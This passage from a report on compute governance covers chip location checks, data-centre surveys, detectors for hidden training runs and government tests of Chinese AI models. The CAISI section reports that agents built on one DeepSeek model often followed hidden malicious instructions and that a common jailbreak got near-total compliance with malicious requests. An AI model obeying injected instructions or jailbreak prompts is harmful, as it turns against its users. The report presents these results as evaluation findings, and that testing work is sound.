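Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond answer rules out China. An owner could cheat by using a radio link, which is faster than fibre at about 300 km per millisecond, but that would extend the limit only to 1,500 km. Radio signals already travel at about the speed of light, so the owner could delay the answer but not speed it up any further.

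A late reply is therefore much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes southern China, but it might also be in Singapore on a congested network. Officials would need servers close to the chips, and some places would still be difficult. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a signal would have to return within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and the chip might need that long just to sign the reply.

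The check shows only where the chip was at one moment, so officials have to repeat it. A thief who extracted the secret key could respond from a different machine. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or in a secure data centre with no internet connection, so somebody would have to go and look. Even a successful check does not show who is renting the chip or what they are running on it.

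### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks possible. Under a June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that let officials verify whether someone had illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply when a company exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they changed hands.

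The mechanism does not have to use signals. Another draft from the House Rules Committee listed periodic inspections, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and location checks by signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the signal check as the toughest of these options.

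Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among the options, so the department might never require location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. This second criticism is sound, although the department could still make its inspections unannounced.

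In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which wrote to Congress in support of the bill, develop location technology and would profit from the bill. The physics is not in doubt, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

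Nvidia also has its own monitoring software, called Fleet Intelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review asked the company about the software in October. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest data-centre operator keep an inventory, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that the technology to meet the Act's requirements exists.

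Another objection is security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could exploit a flaw in the mechanism to find chips at sensitive American sites, or even to disable them. The risk of chips being disabled is greater if the mechanism can change how a chip works. A chip that only signs a number and returns it gives an attacker less to exploit, but its location records would still need protection.

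*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* reported that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026). One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* reported that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, approved it on the day of Huang's testimony (Faisal, 2026).

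Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If it passes this one in December, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Surveying data centres from above

Outsiders can find a large data centre without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and databases, then search satellite images for the site. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with fans, its line of backup generators and, usually, an electrical substation nearby.

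The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing is inside, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers themselves. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure they later calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

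Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same figures to adjust it. Product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

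Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause worse errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits provide a useful check on estimates of a data centre's power. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and their power. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, and companies sometimes change their plans after filing them.

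The researchers then work out which chips the electricity powers. If they have no direct information, they look at which chips the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. This is reasonable for Google or Microsoft, but would give the wrong answer for a company that had filled its building with smuggled chips.

The 46% coverage figure is uncertain, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the survey are in the United States. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together provide a lot of computing power.

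China's data-centre capacity is particularly uncertain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) noted in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of it differed by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, mapped more than 1,000 facilities there and estimated China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Both totals include capacity used for purposes other than AI. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to companies, so outsiders can't check its work as they can Epoch AI's.

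### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a detailed study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China. It describes three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern group had so little cooling equipment that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

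The researchers also had to decide which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured ghosts around them, which happens when an object moves while a satellite takes its picture in different colours. Another image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and cars were parked outside one building. The researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were operating by August. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives their IT power as 170 megawatts, after allowing for racks that were probably empty.

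From Huawei's chip sales, the researchers inferred that the three buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is roughly 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger's range runs from about 3% to 12%, so Horinger is much smaller even at the top of its range.

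The comparison is between two sites, not two countries. Epoch AI found two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and its search may have missed some. At 40% utilisation, Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 36 days.

Satellite pictures can't show whether Huawei uses the site that way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing without requiring something like identity checks on customers. ChinaTalk hopes that officials have a good secret estimate of China's total computing.

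### Chips from other suppliers

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which TSMC also makes. A registry that began at the factory would include these chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. Chinese chips are harder to include, because Huawei has no reason to report to an American registry or to build an American location check into its chips.

For now there are far fewer Huawei chips than Nvidia chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce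 only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, because each of its chips would still be weaker.

Huawei's chips are also staying in China. The company has shelved its plans to sell them worldwide because domestic demand exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). That makes the search area smaller, but American inspectors can't go there.

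Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If those chips each used as much electricity as the ones at Horinger, they would need about 75 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that it can miss data centres in that range. If they were also as fast as the 910C, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks.

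## Checking what the computers are used for

Once officials know where the chips are, they still have to find out what they are used for. Erben and colleagues divide this work into two tasks. One is to confirm the details of declared training runs, since a developer may have understated its compute to stay below a threshold. The other is to find undeclared runs.

Checking a declared run requires different evidence from finding an undeclared one. An inspector who knows about a run can ask for its records and test them. To find an undeclared run, officials need evidence from someone else, such as a cloud company, or from the computers themselves.

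### Checks on cloud customers

Know-your-customer checks would require companies that rent out computing power to vet their customers, much as banks already must. Egan and Heim proposed such a scheme for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Ansari describes a check in which a cloud company would verify a large customer's identity, real owners, key staff and intended use of the computing. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the company would also count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code.

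A customer that rented 20,000 H100s would use 480,000 chip-hours a day and, at 40% utilisation, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. If the cloud company had to warn the regulator at the halfway point, the warning would come after about 72 days. The count of chip-hours gives only an upper limit on the computing used for the run, because the customer may have left chips idle or used them for something else. A customer could also rent from several companies, so a regulator would have to combine their counts.

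In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required such checks for foreign customers, to carry out two executive orders. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect, verify and keep identifying information about foreign customers. The American companies would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The rule counted wilful blindness as knowledge, so a company couldn't have avoided reporting by choosing not to look.

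The rule lost part of its basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the AI reports. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed.

Congress may bring back customer checks through the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on remote use of chips. If the bill became law and the Commerce Department wrote rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also sets out a case for leaving remote access unregulated, which is that the US government can see what Chinese companies are doing when they rent American computing, and could lose that view if they went elsewhere. CNAS's *Closing the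 Remote Access Loop* (2026) instead calls the lack of oversight a glaring gap and warns that American clouds could be supplying China with the computing power it is short of. Customer checks would preserve some of the government's view of Chinese companies' activities, provided the rules did not drive those companies away.

European regulators have limited legal reach over the roughly 75% of data centres that are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for usage records and gives them to the regulator as proof. This would help an honest developer confirm a declared run, but a developer hiding a run would not volunteer its records.

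Customer checks also do little where the developer owns the computers, as Google does, because the company would be checking itself. At such sites, officials need some way to tell from the machines what the computers are being used for.

### How training looks from outside

When a model answers users' questions, which is called inference, it calculates in one direction, from the question to the answer. A training step begins with the same forward pass, but the chip then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Working backwards takes about twice as many calculations as the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these stages together. They use more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests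 arrive at irregular times.

Data-centre engineers already plan around this difference. Servers rarely all need their maximum power at once, so an operator can usually install more of them than the supply could support at full load. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises a study of cloud data centres that found about 21% spare capacity for inference but only 3% for training, because the training servers peaked together.

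Network equipment provides another clue. Chips in a training run must exchange large amounts of data at every step, so a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a very fast shared network, and keeps them for weeks, is probably training a large model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could also ask customers to declare what they are running and compare the answers with what they observe. Activity inside the chip can help distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND that proposes measuring how many of a chip's instructions multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, an operation that AI uses constantly.

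These differences are clear in principle, but a regulator needs to know how often a detector would be wrong. *Governing Through the Cloud* reported that classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, had reached 95% accuracy on records of more than 3,000 AI workloads at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That test involved distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, not separating training from inference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to reliably separate training, inference and non-AI work as a research question. In April 2026 Ansari found no systematic test against people deliberately disguising their work, and no published false-alarm rates for detection by power use. Three studies have since begun to fill those gaps.

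### Three attempts to detect training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to detect machine-learning training. They took nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a leading data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference, and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work.

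Even a 3% error rate can make most alarms false when few jobs are training. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are training. The classifier would flag about 99 of those, but also about 300 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. An alarm would be a good reason to ask the customer about the job, but a poor reason to impose a penalty. The company could set the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training.

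Rahman and Tajdari also went through five rounds of disguising training and improving the classifier in response. Its accuracy averaged 92% against kinds of disguise it had not seen, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. The classifier also did poorly on data-centre chips when trained on consumer chips, so a regulator would need examples from the kind of hardware being monitored.

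A customer who rents a chip can't alter these readings, but the chip's owner controls the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that an inspector could own. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The models it was tested on were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the weights, because it then spends much of its time waiting for its memory.

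They recorded another 680 examples of disguised training, using four methods that slowed the training by 28% to 69%. When tested on each method after learning from the other three, the detector caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four methods. For the remaining method it caught between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule aimed at the weight update. They wrote that rule after seeing the method, so the lower range is a better guide to how the detector would perform against an unfamiliar method. The experiment used a single chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and a frontier run would need many such probes.

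One meter on a data centre's main power supply would be far simpler to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) showed how to detect the once-a-second rhythm of training in that meter's readings. The rhythm varies because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. They therefore adapted a sonar method that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms 1% of the time.

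Each of those tests covered five minutes. A day has 288 such periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Combining a full day of readings brings the rate down. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole run, they could detect at least 87% of runs from a day's readings, even when the most effective method was used. In small-scale training, that method also took about two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model. A company might accept that for a small project, but for a frontier run the extra compute could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

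These power readings all came from a computer simulation, so the results need to be confirmed at a real data centre. The simulated site also gave 90% of its computing power to one job, whereas a real site may run many jobs of similar size. The meter detects a regular rhythm whatever its cause, so other equipment with a similar cycle would set it off.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
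|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Readings built into the chip | Probe on one chip's power cable | Meter on the site's power supply |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 2 or more |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 930 recordings from one chip | Simulation |
| Undisguised work | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training found |
| Main weakness | The chip's owner could falsify the readings | Needs access to each chip | No test at a real site |

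A regulator could combine these methods by putting a cheap meter at each large site and inspecting more closely where the readings were unexpected. None of the methods would show which model a company was training, on what data, or with how much compute in total. Officials would have to get that information from the developer and then check it.

### Confirming a declared run

The simplest check is to compare several figures for the same run. If a developer calculated total compute from the model's design and again from the hardware, and the two totals differed more than tenfold, Erben and colleagues would treat the gap as evidence that something was wrong. They also suggest comparing electricity use. If a site used 40 gigawatt-hours, at about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, its chips ran for a total of roughly 27 million hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer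 that had declared 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same work would need to explain a more than tenfold difference.

A developer that invented a consistent set of figures would still pass a consistency check. Bills from a cloud company are harder to fake, since a separate business keeps them. Estimates from test scores are too rough to settle a case near a threshold. Staff who know the true figures may report them if the law protects whistleblowers from retaliation.

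A much stronger check would have the developer prove how it produced the weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a scheme for this. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works in five steps:

1. At random times, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It calculates a hash, a short code that in practice matches only those exact numbers, and stores the hash where the developer can't change it. In Shavit's example this happens about once every ten days per chip.
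2. The developer keeps a training record. This includes the training data in the order the model saw it, the settings of the run, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer gives the inspector a hash of the record, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
3. The inspector chooses chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
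4. For each hash, the developer must produce the training record that led to those weights.
5. The inspector picks random segments of the record. Each segment runs from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The inspector repeats the training for that segment and sees whether it gives nearly the same result.

The match can only be approximate, because tiny hardware differences make otherwise identical runs produce different results. If the segments match, the inspector can use the record to find out how much compute and what kinds of data the run used, and how the model performs on agreed tests.

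Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights for these checks. Shavit proposes using a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would load the real record onto them. The computers would confirm that it matches the earlier hashes, run the checks, and output only the results.

### How many checks are enough?

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the scheme relies on sampling. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a genuine segment, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

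1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the segments are false and the inspector checks 60, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% are false, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same confidence. The length of the run hardly affects these numbers, so the relative overhead is smaller for longer runs. Sixty segments are 6% of a record with 1,000 segments and 0.6% of one with 10,000. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

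The calculation depends on strong assumptions: the inspector chooses segments at random after the developer has committed to the record, the record covers the whole run, and every false segment fails when the inspector repeats it. If a false segment failed only half the time, 60 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding a problem. Sampling is also much less likely to detect a few false segments than many. If one segment in 10,000 were false, perhaps because it contained a short period of training on prohibited data, 60 checks would find it less than 1% of the time.

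The same formula gives the number of chips to inspect. Shavit counts a stored hash as evidence only if the chip made it after the run passed the threshold, so the guarantee covers runs of at least twice the threshold. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and, after a run passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, uses another 10^26 FLOP on it within 30 days. This would take about 38,600 chips even at full speed. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would record at least one in the 30 days, so about 37% of the company's chips would hold evidence. An inspector who checked six of the company's chips at random would have a 94% chance of finding evidence.

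If several companies each contributed chips to the run, the evidence would be spread more thinly, and an inspector would have to treat all their chips as one stock. In a world stock of 10 million H100s, the same run would leave evidence on about 0.37% of the chips, so the inspector would need to check about 630 a month for a 90% chance of finding it. Shavit estimated that detecting runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate allowed for a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, about twice what Epoch AI had counted by January 2026, so the staffing would still be manageable if the rest of the scheme worked.

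However, the scheme needs a complete list of who owns which chips, and chips that can record their own activity securely. Chips already in use may lack that ability, and it may be impossible to add. Data-centre chips also do work unrelated to AI, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell which ones were training a model. Some would therefore have had to be exempt from recording. Classifiers like those of Rahman and Tajdari could reduce that gap.

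Inspectors may also be unable to recognise a false training record. Shavit builds on methods that were meant to settle who owned a model, and other researchers soon found ways to fool them. A developer trying to hide a forbidden run knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a convincing false one than on the run itself. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. The second measure is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training.

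### What officials could use today

Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the technology for a complete system like Shavit's was not yet available. Some parts are much closer to being ready than others. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware-based mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement on a four-point scale: governments could deploy them now, they need only engineering work, they need research and development, or they are still speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

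| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for finding large computing loads, near-term for identifying AI |
| Classification of workloads | Deployable now where operators cooperate, near-term against disguise |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research and development |

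Ansari gives customer checks the lower, near-term rating because companies would have to coordinate with one another. Identifying a customer takes no new technology, and Ansari considers it easy for any one cloud company. The ratings for power monitoring and classification predate the three experiments, which strengthen the case for both methods, but a simulation and a one-chip test don't amount to a working system.

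Thresholds are set in FLOP, and with on-chip counting each chip would report how many it had performed. The H100 already contains counters that could do this. They are the cheapest starting point, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to deceive. Another design would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The circuits would count down a fixed allowance of computation, and when it ran out the chip would need a new licence to continue. A third design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This would be easier to protect physically, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

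Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work began now, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer prove facts about a training run mathematically, is also among the least mature mechanisms. Rival governments would want the methods that will take longest to build, but a national regulator could start with billing records and power meters.

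Ansari also argues against waiting for hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals that show when somebody has opened a container, and they investigate when a seal is broken. Chips could similarly be made to show signs of tampering. That would suit Shavit's scheme, since its inspectors already examine a sample of chips by hand.

### Training in many places, and compute outside the run

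Customer checks and power meters work best when a developer trains a model at one large site, but developers may have ordinary reasons to use several. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) recommend training across many sites so that Europe can build frontier models. Each meter or cloud company would then record only part of the run. A declared project could report its total, so the sites are harder to monitor when the project is undeclared. Seferis and Fist studied workloads that developers split or alter to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, they conclude that detection is probably possible under realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can see. Rahman and Tajdari add that this depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own chips. It would also require competing companies, perhaps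 in different countries, to share what they know.

Changes in how developers use compute could weaken the methods even at a single site. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which is inference. A detector that looks for the rhythm of ordinary training may find that rhythm less often. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings covered several kinds of training but not reinforcement learning, so their 97% figure may not apply to it.

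Extra compute during use, which training totals don't include, can also make up for a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a task that might require a model trained with 10^26 FLOP if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 FLOP if it can use far more compute for each answer. An inspector could verify the smaller training run correctly and still underestimate what the system could do. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern compute during use and found that 15 rely on technology that large companies already run, but that none is adequate against a state that operates the system itself.

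Monitoring users' requests raises much greater privacy problems than monitoring training. A cloud company may have a few dozen customers large enough to train a frontier model, but a popular AI service has millions of users who type in medical questions and company secrets. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers automated systems that would inspect and keep only records that strongly suggest misuse, but doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially practical. Monitoring only how much computing each user consumes would be less intrusive, but heavy use is becoming normal, so a dangerous user might not stand out.

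The sensors that detect training can also collect secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and that other physical traces have exposed users' text. An inspector's probe that takes 10 million readings a second would therefore need protection from spies, and the developer would want limits on what the probe recorded. One limit could be to keep fewer readings, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in 256.

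## Following developers who do not report

Meters, inspections and customer checks require the cooperation of a developer or a cloud company, or a law that can compel it. A government usually has neither when a foreign laboratory runs its own computers. It can still study the models the laboratory releases, read its research papers and listen to people who have worked there.

### Estimates from public evidence

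Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models from around the world. Its researchers record each model's developer, country and release date. Where they can, they add the number of parameters, the training data, the hardware and the training compute. They also grade how precise each compute figure is. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of three of the truth, and a "likely" one within a factor of ten.

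Some Chinese developers publish more about training than their American competitors do. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek wrote that its model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anyone can put those numbers into the usual formula:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. To do that much computation in that time, each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. This is 35% of its peak speed at 16-bit precision and 17% at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. The figures are plausible together, but they all come from DeepSeek. They also leave out earlier research and experiments, as the company acknowledged.

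If a developer publishes no such figures, outsiders can still measure what its models do. Epoch AI merges scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts all these values until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an *a* of 0.1, a model at 150 should score about 62% and a model at 140 about 38%. Two models can therefore share a scale even if nobody gave them the same test, provided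 other models link the tests.

A small error on this scale can greatly change an estimate of how far behind a country is. If the leading score rises by 15 points a year, a foreign model that is 10 points behind has a lag of eight months. If that gap could be three points larger or smaller, the lag could be anywhere from under six months to more than ten. A model with a middling score might also be excellent at hacking, because the index combines uneven abilities into a single number. The index can't include a model that nobody outside the laboratory has tested.

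### Government tests of foreign models

Governments can run their own tests and keep some secret so that developers can't train for them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks.

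The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that software agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hidden malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

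The jailbreak result matters to a business choosing a model. The capability scores are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Eric Hartford, who publishes modified open-weight models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and no sign that the models sent users' data to China. This is a fair criticism of how officials presented the report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department also promotes American exports, so it has an interest in the result. But the criticism doesn't undermine the scores, and other researchers could download the same models and run the public benchmarks to check them.

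CAISI has since tested several other Chinese models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved on earlier open-weight models but was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at cybersecurity and software engineering. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI also found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. That count helps show where demand is, but it misses copies that people share privately or download elsewhere.

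CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, but about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes that range as broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months. The disagreement is small given how imprecise such estimates are. All of them could miss a stronger model that a laboratory has kept private.

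According to the website of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, the summer's tests covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. They also covered Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, which CAISI tested with Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the release of the weights as still due by 27 July, so the two bodies had examined the model's hacking abilities before anyone could download it, though neither government could have stopped the release. The publication also shows that CAISI continued to publish on Chinese models despite the administration's reported order in June to stop publishing assessments.

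Open weights make these tests easier because an agency can run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through. Testers have less control with a closed foreign model, since they have to send their questions to the company's servers.

### Insiders

An employee may know about a secret model long before outsiders can test it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims, alongside audits, software records and hardware. Employees can report things that monitoring chips and electricity use can't reveal, such as why a company started a training run or which test results it left out.

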